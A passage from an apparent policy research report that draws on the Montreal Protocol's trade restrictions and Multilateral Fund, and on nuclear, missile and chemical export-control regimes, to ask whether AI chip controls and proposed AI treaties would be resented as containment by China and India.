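Pfluger writes that China and India signed the treaty in June 1990, but Talbot reports only that their delegations said they would recommend ratification. China acceded in June 1991, and India ratified the amended treaty on 19 June 1992.

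India continued to complain after it joined. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) describes a move by Australia, backed by the United States, Canada, South Africa and the European Union, to ban India's CFC exports to other developing countries. Rich countries could meanwhile keep up to 15 percent of their production capacity, mainly to supply those same markets. An unnamed diplomat from a developing country blamed the original negotiators for forgetting that India had four CFC producers. This dispute was about trade among members, and the complaint was that Western companies would take India's customers. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* concluded that the promised technology transfer appeared "largely to be a non-starter".

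### The charges of imperialism

Some of the language was much harsher. Talbot reports that delegates from India, Malaysia and other developing countries accused the United States of "economic imperialism" at the London meeting in 1990. Malaysia's representative there rejected "environmental colonialism". Pfluger describes an Indian fear of "green imperialism". Rajan found a sense among Indian policymakers that the treaty was another Northern effort to dominate the South. He traces this suspicion to the early 1970s, when developing countries saw the North's enthusiasm for environmental protection as a way to obstruct their economic progress.

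The delegates who spoke of economic imperialism in 1990 had a commercial complaint, although the charge of obstructing progress comes close to an accusation of containment. They said the United States was forcing them to abandon CFC technology it had sold them, without guaranteeing access to the alternatives. Malaysia's representative was responding to an American proposal that would have given the main donors more votes over the Multilateral Fund. India Environment Portal's *Selfish interests in the guise of altruism* (1993) attacks the treaty fiercely, but it blames economic interests and DuPont, the largest American CFC producer.

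These are accusations of greed, and of domination by rich countries as a group. They do not express a belief that Washington wanted to weaken India or China in particular, or that it would keep withholding technology after they complied. India asked for specific amendments and joined once it had most of them, as a government would if it expected compliance to be rewarded. Fabian's message to his own ministry, which he had no need to soften for foreigners, supports this interpretation. In it he warned of cost and technological dependence.

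The Chinese evidence is thinner and consists mostly of statements to foreign audiences. A delegation that suspected containment might still have talked about fairness, because that argument won allies. Evidence from Chinese archives could change this conclusion, but China's later conduct is at least consistent with a concern about fairness rather than containment. Yang (2023) finds in *Growing Apart* that China and India coordinated their positions against industrialised countries under the treaty until 2016, when they split over limits on a newer group of refrigerants.

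### Why suspicion stayed low, and whether AI chips are different

The ozone treaty's trade restrictions carried little strategic stigma, which is the political disadvantage a measure has when people associate it with one power's rivalry against another. There are several plausible reasons for this, but one treaty is not enough evidence to measure how much each mattered.

The most convincing reason is that rich countries, which made about 85 percent of the world's CFCs, bound themselves first. A country that wants to hold others back by denying them a technology does not normally start by giving it up. In 1990, rich countries agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and they later brought the date forward to 1996, as the consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) shows. They kept exceptions for essential uses and for supplying developing countries,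 which had until 2010 to finish their own phase-out.

An AI treaty could meet this condition only if its members limited themselves too. MIRI's draft partly meets it, because members would accept the same ceiling on training as everyone else, but they would keep their chips. Belfield's agreement would let compliant members keep buying the best chips. The American export controls do not meet the condition, because American companies can still buy the chips that Washington denies to China.

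CFCs also had little military value, although India counted defence, atomic energy and space research among their essential uses. Other coolants could do much the same job, and China and India already made CFCs themselves, so an outside ban could not deprive them of the chemicals. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, have obvious military and intelligence uses, and their supply depends on five countries, none of them China. A ban on selling them to China could hold it back, which makes it easier to believe that the ban is meant to.

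Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals helped by turning the dispute into one about price. Pfluger describes the transition as the exchange of one group of chemicals for another, and notes that consumers did not care which coolant their refrigerator used as long as it worked. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise observes that ozone loss could be solved mainly with technology. This explanation fits 1990 better than 1987. Benedick acknowledged that negotiators had set their targets knowing that the necessary technologies did not yet exist. Once substitutes were on the way, India and China could bargain over who would make them and who would pay.

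Advanced AI chips have no comparable substitute. If the danger comes from what developers can build with a chip, a safe replacement would have to be less capable of building it. The nearest equivalent is probably the rented computing power that MIRI's draft allows, but renting would make a suspicious government more dependent on the members, and India feared the same kind of dependence with the ozone substitutes.

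Scientific agreement mattered too, although it came late. DeSombre points out in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that negotiations began when both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. Strong evidence that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica arrived only weeks after governments adopted the treaty. By March 1989, Ansari was saying that "when Doomsday comes, we are not going to be spared". Later that year, India asked members to exempt developing countries from all limits on CFC use. Even other developing countries refused to support the request, citing the evidence of ozone loss.

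Nobody has a measurement of AI risk as persuasive as the Antarctic ozone hole. An outside government that doubts the danger needs another explanation for a chip ban, and containment is an obvious one. Doubters of the ozone danger in India in the late 1980s also looked for an ulterior motive, but they suspected profit rather than containment.

The United Nations Environment Programme ran the negotiations, which gave outsiders a place to fight for better terms. Outsiders still considered the original treaty unfair, and Malaysia's negotiator said afterwards that developing countries "had been had" at Montreal. In 1989, India threatened to walk out after some rich countries objected to it proposing amendments to a treaty it had not joined. Members then let India present its case, and Mexico sponsored its proposals at the next meeting. India and China agreed to consult each other before either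 joined, despite an unresolved border dispute. The 1990 amendments replaced the rich countries' veto with a rule requiring separate majorities of developed and developing members.

An AI treaty could copy these procedures, but the ozone treaty's membership would be harder to reproduce. The Soviet Union, the main US rival, took part in the ozone negotiations and won a concession for CFC plants it was still building. India could therefore hardly regard the treaty as the work of one Cold War bloc. An AI treaty would have a similar advantage if China joined as a founder, as MIRI intends in its draft, but not if the United States and its chip-supplying allies formed it without China.

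Good relations between Washington and Beijing explain less of China's response than they might seem to. The two had cooperated against the Soviet Union for much of the 1980s, and relations were still fairly warm when China made its main objections in March 1989. That June, Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, and the United States suspended arms sales and high-level contacts. China still moved towards joining the treaty over the next two years, when relations were at their worst since the two countries established diplomatic ties in 1979.

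Warm relations were therefore not necessary, but the quarrel of 1989 was mostly about repression and did not involve CFCs, and China's economy was still far too small for it to be a serious competitor for technological leadership. When members of the US Congress threatened trade restrictions over ozone in 1987, the threat mainly put pressure on the European Community, whose governments were resisting deeper cuts. The ozone restrictions thus arose partly from a dispute among allies, whereas the American chip controls were aimed at China from the start.

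## Was it the trade threat or the money that brought countries into the ozone treaty?

China and India joined the ozone treaty only after its members agreed in London in June 1990 to pay poorer countries for the cost of giving up CFCs. If the payments persuaded them to join, the treaty is weaker evidence that trade restrictions work than its reputation suggests. Accounts of the treaty's success often credit both the payments and the trade restrictions. For example, *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on international coordination of solar geoengineering, says the payments made compliance affordable and the trade restrictions created strong incentives to join.

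### How the Multilateral Fund worked

The Multilateral Fund covered the "incremental costs" of compliance, meaning costs a country had only because of the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needed new equipment to use a substitute for CFCs, the Fund could pay for the conversion, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. It also paid for training, technical advice and national planning.

Rich members contributed in proportion to their United Nations dues. A developing country that wanted money worked with the World Bank or one of three UN agencies to write a national programme, which set out where it used the chemicals and how it would replace them. An Executive Committee then approved the programme and its projects. Developing countries and rich countries each held seven of the committee's fourteen seats, and any decision needed the support of two-thirds of each group, so the donors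 could not decide alone how to spend the money.

The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the first three budgets:

| Years | Budget |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | $160 million, plus $80 million to cover the accession of China and India |
| 1994–96 | $510 million |
| 1997–99 | $540 million |

The extra $80 million was for two countries over three years. India had estimated in 1989 that its switch alone would cost $2 billion, so the size of the first budget can't have persuaded it. The commitment to keep paying probably mattered more, as did the new treaty language tying developing countries' ability to comply to the money they received.

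The timetable also made it easier for developing countries to join. They did not have to freeze their CFC consumption until 1999, so they could collect several years of payments before making any cuts. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India. A government that doubted the donors' good faith risked little by joining, because it could take the early money and reconsider if the payments stopped.

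Chinese officials worried that the funding would stop. In December 1994 the Fund was almost $10 million short of what eligible projects needed, and some experts believed that rich countries had slowed their contributions once developing countries had ratified the treaty. China responded by trying to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals early, while money was still available. In 1996 it said it would meet the treaty's requirements provided it received enough money and technology.

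### What moved China and India

The best evidence on Chinese motives is Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which draws on interviews Zhao held with officials from several ministries, mostly in 1997. The government was divided over joining. The State Planning Commission was opposed because China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals, and because the treaty might slow economic growth. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared for its CFC plants, most of which were new. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the makers of household refrigerators, wanted China to join because members would otherwise refuse to import Chinese refrigerators that used CFCs.

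In 1987, the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the environment agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of joining. The ministries involved were preoccupied with the trade restrictions in Article 4, but they agreed that China should not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. The trade threat thus gave one ministry a strong argument for joining, but the others were not persuaded until money was on offer.

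Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund a driving force in China's ratification and the "dominant incentive" for its compliance. However, Zhao conducted most of the interviews about six years after China joined, and many of the officials interviewed worked for the environment agency, which had gained staff and influence by managing the Fund's projects. By 1999 the office that ran them had more than 40 employees, while the whole agency had about 200. Those officials may have remembered the money as more important than a trade official would have.

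The threat was also more serious for China than its CFC plants suggest, because in 1991 it imported 40 percent of the CFCs it used. It later built enough capacity to reduce that share to 5 percent, but losing those imports in the early 1990s would have caused a shortage. China joined in June 1991, eighteen months before all members had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members. It may have joined to avoid the ban or because it had just secured the money, and the timing fits both explanations equally well.

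Chinese manufacturers were under market pressure. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, while firms that switched to CFC-free technology exported more. Treaty members' ban on importing refrigerators from non-parties had not yet started, so it can't have caused the fall directly. The OECD reports that the experience helped persuade China to bring forward its deadline for phasing out CFCs and halons by five years.

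China was much slower to accept limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide that members added to the treaty in 1992. When Zhao and Ortolano published their study in 2003, China had not ratified that amendment, although this made it ineligible for further grants to test alternatives. A 1997 amendment would also stop members from trading the pesticide with countries that had not accepted the limits. For about ten years, neither the money nor the prospect of trade restrictions overcame the opposition of the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly, which feared that the alternatives would not work on Chinese farms.

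India had less domestic support for joining than China did. Pfluger notes that two-thirds of Indian users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, many of them barely profitable. The environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular. Even accepting foreign money was politically risky, because a vocal minority watched closely for signs of Northern control. Pfluger concludes that payments and technology transfer were the main reason both countries ratified, and that India also wanted to avoid trade sanctions. His ranking is a judgement based on other scholars' research, including Zhao and Ortolano's, so it adds little independent evidence.

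Both governments said they would join if rich countries paid, and both then joined. This is reasonably good evidence that money mattered, although a government that wants money has a reason to say it won't join without it. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, argues that developing countries did not make full use of their strong bargaining position over payments. One possible reason is that the trade restrictions were also pushing them to settle.

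### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade threat brought countries in. It made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its cost of switching to substitutes well above what the Fund was expected to provide. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and it joined in 1992 after the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

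The OECD calls South Korea perhaps the most important example of a country that the trade restrictions brought in, but it also lists other reasons to join, such as technical help and the prospect of financial aid. South Korea later agreed not to draw on the Fund, but it counted as a developing country when it joined, so the prospect of aid may still have been a motive.

Most of the threatened electronics did not contain CFCs, so members could have blocked them only under the last step of Article 4, which covered products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Members dropped that step in 1993 because finding traces of the chemicals would have been very expensive in some products and impossible in others. South Korea had joined a year earlier. If it joined out of fear for its electronics exports, the threat of a restriction was enough, even though members never imposed it.

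Taiwan could not join, because it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it complied anyway. The Fund paid only members, so its money can't explain Taiwan's choice. The trade threat is a likely motive, because Taiwan depended heavily on exports and Article 4 exempted non-parties from trade restrictions if they could show they complied. Taiwan may also have wanted to show that it was a responsible government despite its exclusion, and its compliance doesn't show which motive was stronger.

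### What studies of many countries found

Statistical studies can compare more countries, but they disagree about whether the trade threat mattered. In *Why Cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) modelled each country's decision to ratify the ozone treaty and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. This counts against Barrett's tipping account, in which each new member makes staying out more costly for its trading partners. It does not rule the account out, though, because a government that expected its partners to join might have ratified before they did.

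Beron and colleagues also rejected free-riding as the reason countries had not ratified the treaty. If they are right, some of those countries may have lacked the money or administrative capacity to join, and trade penalties don't provide either.

Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, raise the possibility that neither the trade threat nor the money mattered much to the earliest members. They found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in CFC cuts in the late 1980s. We would expect this if each government had done what suited it, without any treaty.

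In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) models governments as deciding in every period whether to join the ozone treaty. He uses ratification dates to estimate whether each new member sped up or delayed the others, and by how much. The method can detect countries joining because others have joined, but they might do so to protect their trade or because a larger membership makes substitutes cheaper. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* finds that the treaty increased research and invention on alternatives to the chemicals, so the cost of joining was probably falling for reasons unrelated to the threat or the Fund.

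Evidence from many treaties gives more support to the idea that trade restrictions bring countries in. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. Each additional type of trade-restricting provision was associated with about 15 percent more countries joining after the treaty took effect, controlling for the treaty's age and length. Treaties with a funding mechanism also attracted more members.

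The analysis compares treaties that differ in many other ways. When it allows for the total population of the original members, the estimated effect of a treaty's trade restrictiveness falls by almost half and becomes statistically weak. Many of the provisions it counts also have little in common with Article 4, such as rules that require an importing country's consent before a shipment.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, study a different form of trade pressure. Some regional trade agreements require members to comply with the ozone treaty or to control ozone-depleting chemicals, so a country that ignores the treaty could put much more trade at risk than its trade in CFCs. The study found 44 such agreements, the first of which took effect in 1994.

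The researchers estimated how such agreements changed the chance that a country would ratify each of four amendments in a given year:

| Amendment | Increase linked to trade agreements | Further increase linked to ozone clauses |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

The ranges come from two statistical models, and their width shows how much the answer depends on the method. The researchers prefer the model that compares each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. That model can't account for every change within a country. For example, a new government that favours foreign trade might sign trade agreements and ratify environmental treaties in the same year.

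Lundberg and colleagues did not test the original 1987 treaty, because most countries had joined it before these clauses existed. Their results therefore do not explain why China, India or South Korea joined. They do suggest that governments ratify sooner when more of their trade is at stake, although the countries in these agreements were negotiating with trading partners rather than facing exclusion by a rival.

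### Why it is hard to separate the threat from the money

The members created the Fund and extended the export ban to rich countries at the same meeting in 1990, so either could explain a later rise in membership. A successful threat also leaves little evidence. By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, and the 24 countries outside were mostly new states or countries at war. Researchers therefore have no group of otherwise similar countries that faced the full restrictions for years and whose losses they could measure.

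Even with perfect data, it might be impossible to divide the credit between the trade threat and the money. In the model of the decision to join described earlier, a government that sees no risk of containment joins if *A* + *D* + *M* > *C*. Suppose that complying costs it 5, access to members' technology and markets is worth 1, exclusion would cost it a further 2, and the Fund offers 3. The total is 3 with only the threat and 4 with only the money, so neither is enough alone. With both, the total is 6 and the government joins. Since both are necessary in this case, it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

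Paying large countries to join could also have made the trade threat more effective against small ones. The OECD suggests that the Fund brought in China and India, and that their membership then left so little trade outside the treaty that joining was in the interest of practically every other country.

The dates support this only in part. The OECD writes that, apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting. Argentina, for example, signed in June 1988 but ratified only in September 1990, according to the Dutch government's record of the treaty's parties, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (Overheid.nl). But money was clearly not necessary for everyone. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Malaysia and Brazil all ratified before the meeting, when the treaty offered them a ten-year delay and vague promises of help but no Fund.

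### Large home markets and small exporters

A country loses less by staying out of a treaty if it can do without the members. China and India could sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of their own people and expand their own CFC production, so exclusion would have hurt some exporters and caused temporary shortages without stopping the industry. The trade threat alone probably would not have brought China and India in by 1992. Both governments asked for money as a condition of joining, and China's ministries had agreed on that condition while studying the trade restrictions. It is much less certain whether money alone would have been enough.

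A smaller country that depended on exports to members stood to lose more from exclusion. If the government in the example above would lose 5 instead of 2, it would join without any payment. South Korea and Taiwan fit this description, but they are only two cases, and both may have had other motives. Poor countries with little industry had less to lose from trade restrictions, which may be one reason it took until 2012 for every country to ratify the London Amendment.

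South Korea seems to have responded to the threat of losing customers. Belfield's agreement and MIRI's draft would mainly stop outsiders from buying chips and chipmaking equipment, and outsiders could still sell their other goods to members. Only the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose would also keep an outsider's products out of members' markets if they were made using AI from an uncertified country. So South Korea's decision is better evidence for that scheme than for a chip ban. A chip ban might still hurt an outsider more than losing CFCs would have hurt China or India, since few countries could make the chips themselves, but the ozone treaty never tested that kind of threat.

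## Did denying military technology to outsiders keep them out of arms control regimes?

AI chips have military uses, so regimes that restrict trade in nuclear material, missiles and the ingredients of chemical weapons are a closer comparison than the ozone treaty. Outsiders resented all these regimes. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968. But India and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars members from selling certain chemicals to countries outside it. China criticised the missile rules for years, then applied to join the group that wrote them.

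That group is a supplier club, an informal association of exporting countries that agree on a list of sensitive goods and control their sale through national law. The main ones are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, so any member can block an applicant.

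### India and the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country that joins must do so without nuclear weapons and open its nuclear facilities to inspectors. India took part in the negotiations but decided in 1968 not to sign.

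In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to tighten their rules on sales. In 1992, its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that placed all their nuclear facilities under inspection, with an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states. India kept some facilities for weapons, so this rule shut it out of most nuclear trade.

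India had refused to join the NPT six years before its first nuclear test, so the NSG's restrictions can't have caused the refusal. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) is the best-known statement of India's case. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, published the essay after India tested five more devices in May 1998. The "apartheid" was mainly about security. Singh argued that the five nuclear powers kept their weapons and protected their allies, while southern Asia and Africa had no such protection. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964, and India then sought international security guarantees but got none. Singh also accused China of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. In 1995, the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, which he thought made the inequality permanent.

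This comes closer to reading the rules as containment than anything India said about CFCs, because Singh believed the rules left his country weaker than a rival. But he was also defending the tests to foreign readers, and a complaint about discrimination made the tests look principled. *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, an analysis published by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, attributes the tests to a public desire for international recognition and a consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security.

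Pressure to join a related treaty gave India another grievance. The 1996 nuclear test ban could take effect only once 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. Singh called this clause coercive and blamed China for insisting on it. But by his own account, India had already told the negotiators that national security prevented it from joining, so the clause was not its original reason for refusing.

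In September 2008, the NSG granted India a waiver that allowed members to sell it civilian reactors and fuel. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors, maintain its moratorium on nuclear tests and bring its export controls into line with the clubs' rules. India did not have to join the NPT and still has not joined.

The waiver ended much of the denial, which might have reduced India's resentment, but it also gave India most of what it could have gained by joining. India's continued refusal is therefore weak evidence about the effect of trade restrictions. A simpler explanation is that joining would require India to give up weapons it considers necessary against China and Pakistan. In the earlier model of the decision to join, the cost of compliance, *C*, was so high that neither punishment nor access was likely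 to outweigh it. The offer of access did persuade India to make a smaller concession, accepting inspectors at its civilian plants.

China had a similar complaint about the NPT but could join without giving up its weapons. Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, recalled in an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016) that many people had thought the treaty discriminatory, and that China still acceded in the early 1990s, with a statement of reservations.

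### China and the missile club

Seven Western-aligned countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan) announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* (2004), the founders considered China a particular threat and one of the countries whose purchases they most wanted to control. A Chinese official who saw the regime as containment would therefore have been at least partly right.

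China's objections in the 1990s were also about who had written the rules. Chen (1994), in *The Need for a Greater Chinese Role in Missile Non-Proliferation Issues*, argued that American disputes with China over the regime arose because China had not taken part in the original talks. According to a reply by Wolfsthal (1994), Chen's remedy was to bring China into the core group that made decisions. This proposal suggests that Chen did not see containing China as the regime's only possible purpose.

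By then, China was exporting missile technology as well as buying it. In the early 1990s it promised the United States that it would follow the regime's original guidelines, though it was not a member. In *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, a study from a French research institute, Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021) found that most recorded or alleged Chinese sales of whole missiles after 1994 stayed within the formal limits. But they also describe substantial evidence that Chinese companies kept supplying components and expertise, especially to Pakistan, Iran and North Korea.

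The United States tried both sanctions and incentives. It had sanctioned China over proliferation ten times by 2004, but Zaborsky notes that the sanctions had little effect because most of the Chinese companies did no business with American partners. In November 2000, China promised not to help other countries acquire nuclear-capable missiles, which it defined by the regime's limits on payload and range. In return, the State Department offered to discuss letting China launch more American satellites, a profitable business that an earlier agreement had capped at 15 launches. New sanctions in September 2001 ended that offer. The Arms Control Association (2004) reported that China still published a list of controlled missile goods in August 2002, so the satellite launches can't have been its only motive.

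China had more to gain from the NSG. It planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 nuclear reactors over ten years, and American officials had tied nuclear sales to China's export record and its membership of the NSG. In a December 2003 white paper, *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures*, the Chinese government called for a fair, non-discriminatory system in which all countries took part. The next month it applied to join the NSG, even though the group was selective and China had not helped to design it. The members admitted China in May 2004.

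The complaint in the white paper may well have been sincere, but it did not stop China from applying. Membership also did not end every dispute about Chinese exports. The group's rules would have forbidden China from building two reactors in Pakistan, but China insisted on going ahead because it had announced the plan three weeks before it joined.

China applied to the MTCR in the same year, and the members put off its application. Bondaz and colleagues attribute this to objections, above all from the United States, about China's missile capabilities, export record and weak controls. The Arms Control Association (2004) reported that ten other countries, including Romania, Kazakhstan and Slovenia, also failed to get in at the same meeting. But China's application was still under review in April 2026, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a page by the nuclear security nonprofit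 NTI. After a 22-year wait, an applicant has little assurance that it will be admitted, even if it might in principle satisfy the membership rule.

Bondaz and colleagues found that the rejection made Chinese experts more cynical about the regime. Ren Yuanzhe of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in 2012 that it "mainly serves the interests of" developed Western countries, "especially the United States". The researchers also found Chinese academics arguing for stronger export controls between 2006 and 2013, partly to win international acceptance. The government also kept to its public position, saying in a 2021 white paper that it had referred to the MTCR's guidelines when drawing up its own rules and control list (reproduced in China Daily's *China's Export Controls*, 2021).

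Sha Zukang gave the clearest containment reading in a 2021 speech. According to the South China Morning Post's *China should fine-tune nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure*, he accused the United States of making exemptions for itself within the regime while it relaxed limits on South Korea's missiles and armed Taiwan, and said that this added to the "strategic containment of China". In a translation in Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*, he asks whether China should keep complying with the rules at all. He was retired, and the government did not take up the suggestion in its white paper that December. He complained mostly about how leniently the United States treated its allies, rather than about goods that China could not buy.

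China has also stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, a missile agreement that does not deny it any technology. The Code asks countries to limit their ballistic missile programmes and be more open about them, and it had 143 members by 2021. According to Bondaz and colleagues, China has stayed out mainly because it wants to keep its capabilities secret and go on building missiles. They mention that China also worries the Code could turn into something like the MTCR, which suggests that resentment of the MTCR has slightly affected its view of the Code. But China would probably have stayed out even if the MTCR had never existed.

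### India's entry to the clubs

The missile rules also hurt India. In 1992, the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency for buying rocket engine technology from Russia. India nevertheless joined the MTCR in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. Their members wanted India to control its exports and did not require it to give up nuclear weapons. By then the United States also wanted India as a partner and supported its applications. India resented the NPT but was willing to join some other regimes that powerful countries had written, if the terms were acceptable.

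India, however, applied to join the NSG in 2016 and has still not been admitted. China has led the opposition on the grounds that India has not signed the NPT. *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls strengthening the treaty the "goal and criterion" of the group's work. China is holding India to an entry condition in one group while protesting its own exclusion from another. Governments that struggled to join a group may come to support the rules that exclude others.

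Membership does not always bring the expected access either. Zaborsky writes that Brazil joined the MTCR hoping to get technology for its struggling space programme, but the United States pressed it to curb its rocket development. In 1998, the State Department halted a satellite-launching venture for a couple of months and fined Boeing $10 million over technology transfers to Russian and Ukrainian partners, even though both countries belonged to the MTCR. Zaborsky expected China to face the same distrust if it joined.

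### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, is the closest precedent for restricting trade with non-members in goods that have military uses. Members must destroy their chemical weapons and open relevant factories to inspectors. President George H. W. Bush proposed the trade restrictions in 1991. He wanted to create benefits for members and "significant penalties for those that fail to support it", as quoted in Daniel Feakes's essay in the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008).

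The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Two staff members of the organisation that runs the treaty, Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, set out the rules:

| Schedule | Example | Rule for sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons and chemicals with little or no other use | Sarin, mustard gas | Banned since 29 April 1997 |
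| 2: chemicals not made commercially in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Allowed with a certificate at first, banned since 29 April 2000 |
| 3: chemicals that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, used in plastics | Still allowed with a certificate |

The importing country's government must issue the certificate, naming the end users and promising that they will use the chemical only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. In 2003, members considered banning Schedule 3 exports to non-parties but could not agree. They had been willing to ban trade with non-parties in chemicals with small markets, but not in those that industry bought in bulk. Advanced AI chips have far more commercial value than sarin or thiodiglycol, so a chip ban would be more like the Schedule 3 ban that members could not agree on.

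The trade threat had some effect on the country that had proposed it. When the US Senate debated ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, the chemical industry warned that staying out would hurt its exports. A speech in the Congressional Record (1997) put the loss at about $600 million a year, roughly one percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. *Industry, business support CWC*, an article from the same debate, attributes an estimate of $500 million to $600 million to the industry's trade association, but that estimate includes imports as well as exports. Although the threatened loss was small relative to total exports, it gave an influential lobby a reason to support the treaty. The United States ratified days before the treaty took effect. Senators also had security reasons to vote for it, so the debate doesn't show that trade decided the result.

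*Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French, 1999) provides the best comparison across countries. It argues that access to chemicals mattered most to governments that did not fear a chemical attack. Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia traded in the restricted chemicals and ratified despite Arab League calls to stay out until Israel dealt with its nuclear weapons. Several Central African states also stressed access when explaining why they had signed, and Cameroon and Kenya were among the African countries that had ratified.

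Egypt and Syria, which were much closer to the conflict with Israel, refused to sign. Israel signed but decided in 1997 not to ratify, even though, as Feakes notes, the trade restrictions could have damaged its chemical industry. Zanders and French infer most of these motives from the pattern of ratifications and public statements, so they cannot rule out other explanations. But the pattern fits the earlier model, in which trade tips the decision only where joining would do little to weaken a state's security.

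The treaty's growth is weaker evidence that the trade threat worked. The treaty had 87 members when it took effect and has 193 today. Rautenbach and Kumar write that its trade measures effectively promoted universal membership, but they give no data. In 2003, three years after the Schedule 2 ban began, 40 countries were still outside. Members then adopted a plan to recruit them through diplomatic visits, regional seminars and legal help, and by 2007 only 12 remained outside. Feakes thought a lack of money and staff was holding up several of those. The trade restrictions may have made governments more receptive to recruitment, but the number of countries outside fell sharply after members adopted the plan, not after a new penalty.

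Developing countries resented that the Australia Group kept its own export controls after the treaty began. These controls covered chemicals that the treaty did not list and could apply to treaty members. When the United States ratified the treaty, it certified that nothing in the treaty obliged it to weaken its national controls, according to the text reproduced by the Acronym Institute. A country could thus give up chemical weapons, accept inspections and still be refused by Western suppliers. Zanders and French write that this widened the rift between rich and developing countries and that Central African governments objected strongly, but most of the objectors joined the treaty anyway.

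India was among the first to do so, ratifying in September 1996, before the United States. It later declared a chemical arsenal and had to destroy it. Its implementing law, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), describes the treaty as "universal, multilateral and non-discriminatory". Singh drew the same contrast in his essay attacking the NPT, pointing out that India was an original party to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The Indian government therefore did not object in principle to a security treaty that withheld goods from outsiders. China ratified in April 1997.

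### What differed between the regimes

| Regime | Who wrote the rules | Could China and India qualify? | Limits on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | The United States and Soviet Union, in talks that included India | China could keep its weapons; India could not | Five members may keep nuclear weapons |
| NSG | Seven suppliers, from both Cold War blocs | China joined in 2004; India is still waiting | Exports only |
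| MTCR | Seven Western-aligned countries | India joined in 2016; China is still waiting | Exports only |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A United Nations negotiating conference | Any state may join | All members must destroy their stocks |

Governments often complained about who had written the rules, but the terms of entry seem to have mattered more to their decisions. India took part in the NPT talks but refused to join the treaty, while China applied to join the NSG and the MTCR despite having no part in designing them. Having a say may still have made the chemical treaty easier to accept, since negotiators from many countries could remove terms they disliked.

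What a country had to give up to join fits these decisions better than the restrictions it faced. China could join the NPT and India could join the MTCR without disarming, and both did. India could join the NPT only by giving up its nuclear weapons, and it has stayed out whether the restrictions on it were heavy or light. China's long wait to enter the MTCR is a different problem, because China wanted to join but the members distrusted it and would not let it in. China's resentment followed that exclusion.

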